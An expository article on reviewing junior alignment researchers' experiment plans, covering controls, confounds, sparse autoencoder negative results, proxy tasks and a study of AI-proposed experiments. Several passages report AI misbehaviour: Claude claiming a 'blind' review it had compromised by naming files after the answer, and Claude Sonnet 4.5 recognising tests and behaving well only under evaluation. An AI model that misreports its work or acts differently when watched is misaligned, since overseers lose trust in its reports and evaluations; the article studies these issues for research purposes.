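# Critiquing a junior researcher's plan before experiments are run

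## What a plan review is, and the terms it uses

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. In this field, a plan review means questioning a proposed experiment before anyone runs it. The review happens in writing or in conversation, usually between a mentor, the experienced researcher who reviews the plan, and a mentee, the junior researcher who wrote it. Unlike a journal referee, who judges finished results, the mentor has only the plan to judge.

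Suppose a mentee brings one page to the weekly meeting. Language models often flatter their users, agreeing with people who are plainly wrong, a habit that researchers call sycophancy. The mentee wants to train it out of one model. The plan is to take an openly available model, train it further on 2,000 conversations in which the assistant politely corrects the user, and compare its score on a standard sycophancy test before and after. Preparing the conversations will take most of a week. The mentor likes the topic but asks four questions before approving the run:

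1. Which result would change the plan? The mentee means to train on more data if the score improves, and also if it doesn't, so as things stand the run will decide nothing.
2. What do you expect to see? The mentee has to write down a number, and how confident they are in it, before the result is in.
3. How does the experiment bear on the safety claim, the statement about the safety or alignment of AI systems that it should support or weaken? If the claim is that training can make a model honest, a better score is weak support, because a model that had merely learned to contradict people might earn one too.
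4. What is the first test, the smallest experiment that could show the plan is not worth carrying out in full? Here it could be an hour of chatting with the untrained model after telling it to correct the user's mistakes, since training has less to offer if the instruction alone ends the flattery.

Mentors' published advice contains versions of all four, though this is not an official checklist. In *Common advice #3* (2026), a researcher who posts as LawrenceC suggests concentrating on questions where an unexpected answer would change the main conclusion. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, tells junior researchers in *My Research Process* (2025) to write down predictions before pursuing an idea, and to keep asking which work leads to better outcomes from very capable AI. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), Ethan Perez of Anthropic writes that he looks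 for collaborators who can, among other things, design a minimal experiment.

### The parts of an alignment experiment

Most experiments of this kind have five parts: a model, some data, an intervention (what the researcher does to the model), a measurement and a comparison. A well-known result on "subliminal learning", summarised on Anthropic's fellowship page, has all five. Researchers had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers, and it developed the same preference, though the numbers had nothing to do with owls. The effect appeared only when teacher and student shared a base model, meaning the same underlying network before any specialised training.

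| Part | Subliminal learning | The mentee's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A student that shares the teacher's base model | One openly available model |
| Data | Number sequences from an owl-loving teacher | 2,000 conversations with polite corrections |
| Intervention | Training the student on the numbers | Training the model on the conversations |
| Measurement | Whether the student now prefers owls | Score on a sycophancy test |
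| Comparison | A student with a different base model | The same model before training |

The intervention in both columns is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while prompting changes only the text the model reads, so it is much quicker to try. Perez puts the options in order and wants a very strong reason for skipping any of them. A researcher first sends 10 to 100 messages in a chat window, then adds a few hand-written examples to the prompt, then adds as many labelled examples as will fit, and then samples many answers and keeps the best. Supervised fine-tuning, the kind in the mentee's plan, is fifth. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own outputs, is the last resort because the runs take longer and the code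 is more complicated. The mentee's plan starts at step five, so a mentor who knows this order would ask about steps one to four first.

The mentee plans to use a benchmark as the measurement. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, which lets researchers compare different models or versions of the same model. Benchmarks are convenient, but people can easily conclude too much from the scores.

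### Control conditions, confounds, proxy measures and calibration

A control condition is a comparison run that differs from the main run only in the factor under test. The mentee's before-and-after comparison doesn't meet this definition, because any further training on 2,000 conversations might change the model's manner, whatever the conversations contain. A drop in flattery would therefore not show that the corrections caused it. A proper control would be a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 2,000 ordinary conversations of similar length from the same source. This roughly doubles the compute required, which is one reason mentees leave it out and one reason to raise it before the experiments are run.

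A confound is a second difference between two conditions that could explain the result equally well. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, a former fellow's account of a research fellowship in early 2026, gives an example. The fellow had two datasets, one showing some behaviour and one not, and asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to have other copies of itself inspect them "blindly" and guess the behaviour. Claude frequently put the answer in the file name, as in "examples-of-sycophancy". The files then differed in name as well as content, so the fellow could learn nothing about the data from a correct guess. Claude still reported that it had carried out a blind review.

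Confounds can also come from settings that nobody checked. In *My most common advice for junior researchers* (2026), LawrenceC admits to having worked on research where a model's reasoning was disabled by accident. If that happens in only one condition, the comparison can't isolate the effect being tested.

A proxy measure is an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one the claim is about, as the sycophancy score does for honesty. LawrenceC shows how the two can differ with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With ten disks the shortest solution has 1,023 moves, and models that had to write out every one scored zero. In the response that LawrenceC reproduces, Claude Opus 4 showed that it could implement the algorithm but declined to write out the moves, calling the task tedious and error-prone. The score therefore measured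 willingness rather than the ability to reason through the puzzle. Researchers still need proxies because nobody can read many thousands of outputs by eye, and Perez recommends finding an automatic one for that reason. In a plan review, the mentor asks what else could change the proxy's value.

Calibration is how closely a person's stated probabilities match how often the predicted things happen. A mentee who gives 70% to each of ten predictions is well calibrated if about seven come true. New researchers tend not to be well calibrated. In Nanda's experience, people generally become convinced of their ideas long before their intuitions are good enough to justify it. He does not regard this as a disaster, because conviction keeps a project going through its bad weeks. But this early conviction makes a mentee's enthusiasm weak evidence that a plan will work.

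### Mentored fellowships

Much of this questioning happens in short fellowships, where a wasted week is hard to make up. One of the main ones is MATS, a nonprofit programme that pairs junior researchers with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other organisations. According to *Autumn 2026*, MATS's own description of the programme, the latest cohort worked in Berkeley and London for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December. Fellows could expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages on Slack. Most also met weekly with a research manager, who helps with strategy and stalled projects. MATS has announced that the next cohort will run for twelve weeks from January 2027.

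MATS asks fellows to work forty hours a week, and they are guaranteed at least one hour of their mentor's time in that week. Many get more. At the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that takes MATS fellows, two or three hours a week is not uncommon. In *Apply for Alignment Mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex Cloud*, Turner and Cloud promise a weekly meeting of about 45 minutes with each of them, and contrast this with a half-hour call to a remote mentor. If a mentor misses a flaw in a plan at one meeting, the fellow can spend a week on it, a tenth of the autumn programme, before the mentor sees the results. Slack shortens that delay if the mentor answers quickly. Some mentors reply within a day, but Perez warns that he may take as long as seven. He asks for daily written updates, partly so that he can catch misspent effort before the next meeting.

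A mentor who spends an hour reviewing one mentee's plan has an hour less for other mentees. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that AI safety organisations are short of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones.

MATS fellows traditionally submit a Research Plan midway through the programme, and research managers often give feedback on plans, as MATS (2026) explained to applicants in January. By the midpoint, most fellows will already have run many experiments, so review before a run has to happen informally, in the weekly meeting, on Slack, or in comments on a shared document. The Anthropic mentors within MATS use a more deliberate process. Mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows get about a week to try them out and de-risk them, which means finding out with little effort whether part of a project can work before building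 it. Fellows state their preferences and receive a project only after this trial. The project's primary mentor makes the main decisions at key milestones.

Anthropic also runs its own four-month fellowship, which provides about $15,000 a month for computing. Mentors there also pitch ideas, and fellows choose a project and shape it with them. In both settings, a mentee's plan is often a version of the mentor's own idea, so the mentor may find it hard to notice if the idea itself is weak.

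### Two beliefs about early critique, and a rival

Mentors who spend scarce hours on plans usually believe that critique before a run prevents wasted work. LawrenceC writes that every researcher has lost hours or days, if not weeks or months, to fruitless lines of investigation, and that a few basic checks could often have saved the time. Some of those checks require only the plan, such as whether the idea makes sense, whether the prompt is the right one, and whether the data has an obvious bias. Others require output, such as reading a typical output or counting how many of a model's actions succeeded. A plan review can cover only the first kind, unless the first test supplies some output early.

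The other belief is that critique before a run teaches more than correction afterwards. Nanda compares a mentor's answers to labelled examples in machine learning, which tell the learner the right response directly. He compares doing research alone to slow reinforcement learning, where the learner acts, waits and gets a result that is hard to interpret. He advises mentees to predict the mentor's answer before asking, and to examine the reasoning wherever the prediction and the answer differ. The argument is strongest for decisions with slow feedback. An experiment may return a result in hours or days, but it can take months to learn whether the research idea behind it was good, while a mentor can give an opinion the same afternoon.

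A plan review may save a week without teaching the mentee anything, if the mentee simply does as told. A long argument over a sound plan may teach a great deal but save no time. LawrenceC notes in *Common advice #3* that asking "why" too many times can also feel adversarial, especially to a new collaborator, and suggests saying outright that the aim is to make the work stronger.

The belief that a quick run teaches more than discussion opposes both. Perez's advice leans this way, and so does classroom research on productive failure, a teaching design in which learners attempt a problem before being taught and the teaching then builds on their attempts. Nanda supports both sides. He thinks the best way to become calibrated is generally to pursue an exciting idea and watch it fail in unexpected ways, and he has found that this helps mentees who are too attached to a flawed idea to take criticism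 of it. The former fellow who wrote *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* sometimes found out at a weekly project meeting that a full day had gone into something "doomed from the start". The fellow calls this a little soul-crushing, but also "very educational". An earlier review might have saved the day's work, but it might also have removed the lesson. Apart from the classroom research, this evidence is testimony from mentors and one fellow about what worked for them, without a comparison group.

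Part of the disagreement is about how long experiments take, and that has changed. The same fellow began by leaving experiments to run overnight, then switched from two processors for eight hours to 32 processors for half an hour, which do the same work. When a result takes thirty minutes and the next meeting is four days off, waiting for the mentor delays the work more than running the experiment does. AI coding agents have also made experiments quicker to write. But when the fellow had Claude working on four substantial experiments at once, all four had critical logical flaws, because one person could not keep enough of each design in mind to supervise it.

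## Does the experiment bear on the safety claim? Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

The mentee who wanted to train away flattery hoped to learn about honesty but planned to measure a sycophancy score. Experienced researchers can make the same mistake on a larger scale. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which Nanda leads, spent most of 2024 on a tool called the sparse autoencoder and judged progress largely by numbers with no clear connection to safety. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team then tried the tool on a safety task, got a poor result and cut back its sparse autoencoder research.

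This case shows, in hindsight, what a reviewer could have asked at the start of 2024, but it does not document a plan review in which anyone asked it.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by looking at what happens inside it. Each layer of a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. Individual entries are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that the model has more concepts than entries, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many entries.

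A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites this list in a form people might be able to read. An encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of "latents", nearly all of them zero, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the original activations from the few nonzero latents. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 latents, of which roughly 80 to 320 were active at a time. If training goes well, each latent responds to one concept, such as Arabic text or the Byzantine Empire, two examples listed in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025).

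Nobody chooses these concepts in advance. In the basic design, training simply lowers this quantity:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the rebuilt list and z is the list of latents. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total activity of the latents, so minimizing it pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Many newer designs control the number of active latents directly. Either way, the formula doesn't measure safety, or even whether a person could understand the latents.

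At their most ambitious, researchers nevertheless hoped that a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts would let them check that it wasn't deceiving anyone. In a comment on the post by Smith and colleagues, Sam Marks of Anthropic calls this plan "enumerative safety" and suspects that it explains much of the excitement about sparse autoencoders. More modest hopes included debugging strange failures and finding out whether a model was only pretending to share its developers' aims.

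### Four steps from the claim to the comparison

A reviewer can check whether an experiment bears on a safety claim by asking for four things: the claim, what one would observe if it were true, what the experiment measures, and what the experiment compares that measurement with.

| Step | Work on better autoencoders, 2024 | Harmful-intent test, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety claim | Sparse autoencoders expose concepts that help make models safe | The same |
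| Expected observation | More accurate rebuilding from few latents | A detector made of a few latents copes with unfamiliar harmful prompts |
| Quantity measured | Reconstruction error at a given sparsity | Accuracy at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones |
| Comparison | Other sparse autoencoders | A simple detector that uses the raw activations |

The second step of the 2024 chain fails because accurate rebuilding would follow if the latents were the model's real concepts, but could also follow if they weren't. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give an extreme case in *SAEBench*. An autoencoder with unlimited latents could assign a separate one to every possible list of activations. It would then rebuild everything perfectly with a single active latent each time, but a researcher would learn nothing from it.

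The comparison was also too narrow, because testing autoencoders only against each other can show which is best, but not whether a safety researcher should use one at all.

Published work from the period fits this pattern. In an early progress update, the Google DeepMind team gave its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing further basic science on them. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced a new autoencoder design, and their main result was better reconstruction at a given sparsity. With *Gemma Scope* (2024), the team released more than 2,000 trained autoencoders for other researchers to use.

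Researchers relied on reconstruction error because they could measure it and had no answer key for the concepts inside a language model. Karvonen and colleagues regard good reconstruction at a given sparsity as necessary but not sufficient. They also found that a design called Matryoshka was substantially better at keeping separate concepts apart but slightly worse on the usual proxy measures, so a team that picked designs by reconstruction alone would have rejected it.

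Korznikov and colleagues later measured how far the proxy can diverge from the claim. Because the true features of real models are unknown, they built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, making some much rarer than others, as in real models. All four autoencoder designs looked respectable on the proxy, explaining about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth 43%. They found the most frequent features and missed nearly all the rare ones. This is discouraging for safety work because a concept such as deception may well be rare in ordinary text.

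Looking back, the team says it could not tell what level of error would have been good enough. Nanda says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, that he doesn't think he learned that much in the first half of 2024. The work showed that the method still functioned on very large models, which was worth knowing, but it did not show what the method was useful for.

### The harmful-intent test

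For its later test, the team looked for a task that had an objective score, mattered to other people, and might favour sparse autoencoders. It chose detecting prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. Some of these prompts contained a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round a model's refusals.

The baseline was a linear probe, a common method that takes little compute. It takes a weighted sum of the raw activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The competing detectors were limited to one or a few of the autoencoder's latents.

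Smith and colleagues expected a detector with only a few meaningful latents to do better than the linear probe on new jailbreaks, though not on familiar kinds of prompt. A probe with thousands of weights can fit accidental patterns in its training data. They reasoned that a detector with so few latents would have to rely on the concept itself.

They fitted the detectors on 4,046 prompts, checked them on 1,014 more of the same kinds, and tried them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, which disguised harmful requests in other ways. Both the training prompts and those from other datasets included harmless prompts that looked harmful. For example, some training prompts quoted a harmful request and asked only how many words it contained, and some prompts from the other datasets asked the model to repeat such a request in capitals.

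The team scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and the familiar test prompts, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, a detector did well on familiar prompts but fell behind the probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. In their summary, Smith and colleagues call the performance distinctly worse, but in the detailed results they describe the remaining gap as generally small.

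The team also checked whether the autoencoders' training data explained the gap. The *Gemma Scope* versions had not been trained on a chat model's own replies, so the team trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

The team also tested the effect of reconstruction error by fitting a linear probe to the rebuilt activations instead of the original activations. With the original autoencoders, the probe's score fell by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, more than 25 times as much, so the loss of the information the autoencoder discarded was hardly noticeable on familiar prompts.

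The test had its own weaknesses. The baseline was at 0.999, so the autoencoders could hardly beat it, although the team would have found a close result from a clearly different method encouraging. A reviewer could have suggested running the linear probe alone first, which would have revealed this problem with little work. The linear probe also benefited from data that the autoencoders had helped clean. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was responding to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this confound and others like it.

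One commenter objected that the test started from a human definition of harmful intent, whereas an autoencoder might find the model's own, slightly different version. The commenter thought predicting what the model does next, such as whether it refuses, would be a fairer test. Smith and colleagues became less sure that even a perfect sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. So the second step of the chain was doubtful in the 2025 test too, though much less so than in 2024.

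The DeepMind team found this result disheartening but not enough on its own to justify changing course. Other groups had found similar problems. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found no overall advantage for autoencoder-based probes across 113 classification tasks. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall being "initially tricked" by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this project and DeepMind's, so the two sets of findings are not fully independent. Based on all this evidence, the DeepMind team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It kept them as a tool and said that others should still work on their limitations.

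The episode only partly supports early critique. A reviewer could have seen in early 2024 that reconstruction error was weak evidence of usefulness, and running more experiments at once would not have helped while they all measured the same thing. But the argument that sparse detectors would generalise better convinced a team of specialists and would probably have convinced a reviewer too, and it took an experiment to overturn it. A test in early 2024 might also have been less conclusive, because the team could have blamed a failure on faults that later designs would fix.

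### Proxy tasks tied to a stated goal

The Google DeepMind team drew a general lesson in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. Researchers should name a "North Star", a meaningful stepping stone towards safe AI, and then pick a proxy task, something they can try on today's models that tracks progress towards it. To check a proxy task, they should ask whether success would make them believe the goal was closer. Reducing reconstruction error fails this check because the team sees no clear goal it corresponds to.

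Its main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and a prompt about real use, and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour reappeared at about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple method. The goal is to stop future models from acting differently under test, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model. The DeepMind team acknowledges a possible confound, which is that the subtraction might itself make the model misbehave.

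Proxy tasks can also drift from the safety claim. The team warns that a lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by catching models that write "I should lie now", but miss real strategic deception. Measures meant to improve on reconstruction error have had similar problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the SAEBench suite and found that two of its measures, at some settings, gave autoencoders worse scores the longer they were trained. In a comparison of similar autoencoders, only seven of 34 measures could reliably tell the variants apart. Four of those seven were measures of reconstruction, the kind furthest from the safety claim.

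The latents' interpretability is not a safe substitute either. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared autoencoders' interpretability scores with how well they could steer a model's outputs. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so in a random pair, the more interpretable autoencoder was also better for steering roughly 65% of the time. Korznikov and colleagues added a control that many earlier studies lacked. They tested autoencoders with one component fixed at random values or held close to them. These scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model. Such autoencoders are an obvious control for a mentor to ask for when reviewing a plan in this area.

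### Detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones

Peng and colleagues reply that the negative results come from the wrong kind of task. Detecting harmful intent starts with a concept the researcher has already chosen, and there are many good ways to look for a known concept. They argue that sparse autoencoders are better for finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. In one study, researchers wanted to know what made people click on news headlines. They used an autoencoder to propose concepts from a large set of headlines, and got more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods produced. Movva worked on that study too, so the argument relies partly on the group's own results.

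An unreliable latent does less damage in discovery than in monitoring. Once a latent has led researchers to a concept, they can label the data for that concept directly and check whether the pattern holds, without using the autoencoder again. A safety monitor that depends on the same latent fails to give a warning each time the latent misses the concept.

Nanda largely agrees with this division, and the question-mark latent is a small example of discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues are less convinced, because simple baselines gave them similar results when they looked for spurious patterns and poor-quality data.

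Anthropic's use of sparse autoencoders gives the reply some support. *Circuits Updates* (2026), from Anthropic, describes them as a valuable tool for characterising safety-relevant behaviour. Anthropic's researchers typically start with a transcript that worries them and investigate it using the latents that were active. Even a short transcript can produce thousands of active latents, many of them about syntax, so members of Anthropic's fellowship tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. A model judge preferred the resulting descriptions for completeness 77% of the time. But the descriptions were less distinctive, and were matched to the right turn out of ten in 74% of cases, compared with 95% for the usual method. This compares two autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether either is better than simply reading the transcript.

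The distinction changes what a mentee should write in the plan. If the plan claims that sparse autoencoders will detect deception, it needs to compare them with a linear probe. If it claims that they will suggest causes of this behaviour that the researchers hadn't considered, it needs to compare them with other ways of generating ideas, such as reading the model's written reasoning, and then include an independent test of whatever they suggest.

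### When the path to impact isn't visible yet

A reviewer who always asks for the full chain may block work that has no chain yet. Richard Ngo makes this objection in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical effects of a theory before inventing it. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work. The DeepMind team concedes that Ngo might be right about the biggest breakthroughs and wants some researchers to follow their curiosity in this way, but it thinks too many already do.

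Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic offers a counterexample. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for validation at the end of a project but not particularly helpful during it. In one MATS project he supervised, the researchers started with a vague question about what a model's "Assistant" character is and spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They eventually found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to that character. Only then did they form testable questions, such as whether strengthening that direction makes a model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind's researchers accept that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with proxy tasks. They attribute such successes partly to good research taste and early access to new models, which most mentees lack.

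In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team has since shifted from trying to break models down completely into understandable parts to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also continues to do basic science.

The DeepMind team compromises by limiting the time spent exploring. Its researchers aim to know within two weeks whether a direction shows promise, and then look for a task that could validate their findings. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once before moving on. They often recommend that people early in their careers choose a tentative proxy task at the start, explore for a few days, and then change the task if something better has turned up. A mentor reviewing a plan can ask for this much without requiring the mentee to explain how the work will make AI safe.

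## Which result would change the plan? 415 small experiments registered in advance

In 2024 the Google DeepMind team kept lowering reconstruction error without knowing what level would be good enough, so it is hard to name a result that would have made the team stop. In *Strong Inference*, the biophysicist Platt (1964) would ask researchers in this position what experiment could disprove their hypothesis, or what hypothesis their experiment disproves. A mentor reviewing a plan will mostly ask the second question, because the mentee brings an experiment.

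In Platt's method, a researcher lists competing explanations, designs an experiment whose possible outcomes would each rule out at least one of them, and runs it carefully enough to get a clear answer. The researcher then repeats the process with the remaining explanations. Platt believed that molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing so quickly because researchers in those fields worked this way every day. He thought it was worth having a strong group debate every experiment in advance in physics, where running costs reached a million dollars.

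Yet one of Platt's best examples took a single night. Three physicists thought of a test over supper, had rearranged their apparatus by midnight, and by 4 a.m. had a signal showing that some particle reactions are not symmetric between left and right. They could work that fast because other physicists had already framed the question so that it had two possible answers. Platt chose fields that were doing well and described how people in them worked, so his essay argues for the method more than it tests it.

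Fudge and Turko, in *The best predictions in experimental biology are critical and persuasive* (2020), point out that getting from a list of explanations to a decisive experiment is harder than Platt makes it sound. They work out what each explanation predicts, then ask whether you would have to give up the explanation if the prediction turned out false, and whether a sceptic would take the explanation more seriously if it turned out true.

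In one example, students saw springtails, tiny insect-like animals, floating in rafts on tide pools. One explanation was that the rafts were mating groups, in which case the species must reproduce sexually. Finding that it doesn't would rule out the idea, but finding that it does would convince nobody, since most animals reproduce sexually. Another explanation was that surface tension pulls the animals together, as it does with cereal in a bowl of milk. Soap should then break up the rafts, but it might also do so by poisoning springtails that were paddling towards each other. Cooling the water is a better test. If paddling forms the rafts, there should be fewer of them, because cold animals stop paddling. If surface tension forms them, they should form more readily, because surface tension rises in cold water.

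The same questions improve the mentee's sycophancy plan, in which a model that simply contradicts users could score as well as an honest one. Only the honest model would agree with users who are right, so the mentee could distinguish the two by adding 100 conversations in which the user is right. This would take very little work, and the mentee would learn something about the safety claim from either result.

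If this search leads to paralysis, Fudge and Turko recommend running an imperfect experiment, because new observations can get a project moving again.

### What a test is worth

Doctors face a similar choice when they order tests. *Deciding when to test* (2014), a chapter in a medical textbook, opens with advice from an emergency department poster to skip a test if you would do the same thing whatever the result. A test is most likely to help when the doctor is unsure, because an imperfect test won't change the treatment if the disease is already nearly certain or nearly ruled out.

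Suppose that continuing a project is worth 10 if its claim is true and −4 if it is false, while stopping is worth 0. If the mentee gives the claim a 40% chance, continuing is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6 on average, so without a test the mentee should continue. Continuing breaks even at a probability of 4/14, or about 29%, so a test is useful only if some result could lower the probability below that.

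| Test | Chance the claim is true after a good result | Chance after a bad result | Best choice after a bad result | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 1.6 |
| Right 60% of the time | 50% | 31% | Continue | 1.6 |
| Right 80% of the time | 73% | 14% | Stop | 2.72 |
| Always right | 100% | 0% | Stop | 4.0 |

The perfect test adds 2.4 because it stops the mentee from continuing with a false claim. The 60% test shifts the mentee's beliefs, but even a bad result leaves the claim with a 31% chance of being true, just above break-even, so the mentee continues whatever the result. With these payoffs and this starting probability, a test has to be right more than 62.5% of the time to add any value.

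The statistician I. J. Good proved the general rule in 1967, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof. It comes down to one inequality:

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

g(k, j) is the payoff of choice j when the test gives result k, weighted by the probability of that result. On the left, the mentee sees the result before picking the best choice, while on the right, the mentee must make one choice for all results. For the perfect test, continuing contributes 4 if the claim is true and −2.4 if it is false. The left side is 4 + 0, because the mentee stops in the bad case, and the right side is 4 − 2.4 = 1.6. For the 60% test, the contributions are 1.44 and 0.16. Both are positive, so the mentee continues whatever the result, and both sides equal 1.6.

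Free information therefore never hurts on average, and it helps if there is any chance that it will change the choice. But "free" is a strong condition, since Ahmed and Salow note in *Don't Look Now* that it rules out spending money or time and missing other opportunities. The 80% test is worth 1.12, so the mentee should skip it if the money, time and opportunities it uses up are worth more than that.

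The proof also assumes, as Skyrms makes explicit, that people know they will update their beliefs correctly and then act on them. A mentee who is attached to an idea may do neither. If the mentee would explain away any bad result, even a perfect test adds nothing, so it helps to write down in advance what will count as a bad result.

The example can make weak experiments look worse than they are. If two independent 60% tests both come out badly, the claim's probability falls to 23%, which is below break-even. The pair is worth about 0.22, although either test alone is worth nothing. So a mentee who runs several quick, noisy experiments may be acting sensibly, as long as the experiments don't share a flaw and the mentee is willing to stop if the results are bad.

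### Six models, seven papers and 415 proposals

In *RTASTE*, Kanke (2026) wanted to know whether AI models have research taste, a sense of which experiments are worth running before anyone knows the results. Kanke collected 415 small experiments, each designed by an AI model and each with a registered threshold. The threshold is a numerical result, fixed before the run, that will count as the predicted outcome.

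The models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Spark 1.3. Each read seven language-processing papers from August or September 2026, chosen to be recent so that few follow-up studies existed to copy. For each paper, a model proposed five inexpensive experiments, each with a hypothesis, a method and a threshold. After committing to these, it gave the probability that each result would pass and ranked the five by how much they deserved pursuing. Each model did this for every paper once alone and once as a team of four copies. That should have produced 84 sets of five, but one provider refused the requests for one set.

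AI agents then tried to build and run every proposal, including those ranked last, with at most 45 minutes on a one-GPU machine. Trying them all is the study's main strength, because researchers rarely learn what their rejected experiments would have shown. Kanke reran the finished code on a fresh machine to see whether each result passed. Three AI auditors judged whether each experiment had followed its plan and produced valid evidence, and rated its research value from 0 to 3. Two other AI judges searched for earlier work.

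By these judgments, 194 of the 415 experiments were sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper with an idea that was not obvious, meaning AI reviewers thought few or none of ten researchers would have listed it. Many proposals were predictable. For one paper, on faster text generation, the four larger models all listed the same check first, both alone and in teams.

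These counts depend heavily on the judges. Kanke tested the three auditors by planting a defect in copies of ten experiments from one paper. A majority of the auditors caught eight of the defects and raised no false alarms on the originals. But pairs of auditors agreed little on whether an experiment had followed its plan, scoring only 0.09 to 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed better on research value, at 0.56 to 0.69. One novelty judge found close earlier work for 28 experiments and the other for 117. Two of the three auditors had also proposed experiments, and those two were the only agents that built them. No human researcher rated the same experiments, so shared blind spots would be hard to detect.

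### Rankings, forecasts and one round of critique

A model's top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. This is weak evidence of taste, because taking the experiment the model wrote down first did about as well. The ranking did better by 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 15. Models tended to write obvious experiments first and then rank them in roughly that order. They also favoured experiments that were likely to pass. The top choice passed its threshold in 47% of sets and the bottom choice in 29%.

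A mentor can look for the same habit in a mentee. The experiment at the top of the list may be there because it came to mind first or because it will probably work, and neither is a good reason to run it.

The forecasts were somewhat better than the rankings. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a miss), so lower is better. The models scored 0.192, against 0.240 for a forecast based only on the pass rate for the other papers. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five written plans, did about as well as the copy that had designed the experiments. This is mildly encouraging for plan review because it suggests that an outsider can judge a plan's prospects by reading it. But each plan had to be complete enough for a separate agent to build, and few mentees write plans in that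 much detail.

The team results are more direct evidence about critique before a run. In each team, two copies of a model drafted experiments independently, a third criticised the drafts, and a fourth revised them into a final set of five. Team sets contained on average 0.71 more experiments that were sound, valuable and new than sets from single models, but the confidence interval ran from −0.10 to 1.52, so there may be no gain. The two smaller models gained most, with about one more such experiment per set. Critique and revision changed the design of the experiments more than the choice of topic. Teams set stricter thresholds and gave lower probabilities. Teams also had two sets of drafts to choose from, so the whole gain can't be attributed to critique.

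The costs support running cheap experiments at once. A single model's set of five cost about $15, including the design work, and a team's cost about $24. Per $100, single models produced 13 sound, valuable and new experiments, and teams produced 11. The median experiment took 12 minutes to build. At those prices, running all five is easier than arguing over their order, although somebody still has to understand the results. The study can't show whether critique teaches anything, because the models never saw their results or tried again.

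### The same finding at 5 points and 8 points

One group of experiments shows how much a verdict can depend on the threshold. *AURORA-LM* (Liang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model in which an encoder turns text into lists of numbers, a second network learns to produce such lists by removing noise from random ones, and a decoder turns the finished lists back into words. Four of Kanke's sets included an experiment on whether the second network's own errors harm decoding more than random errors of the same size.

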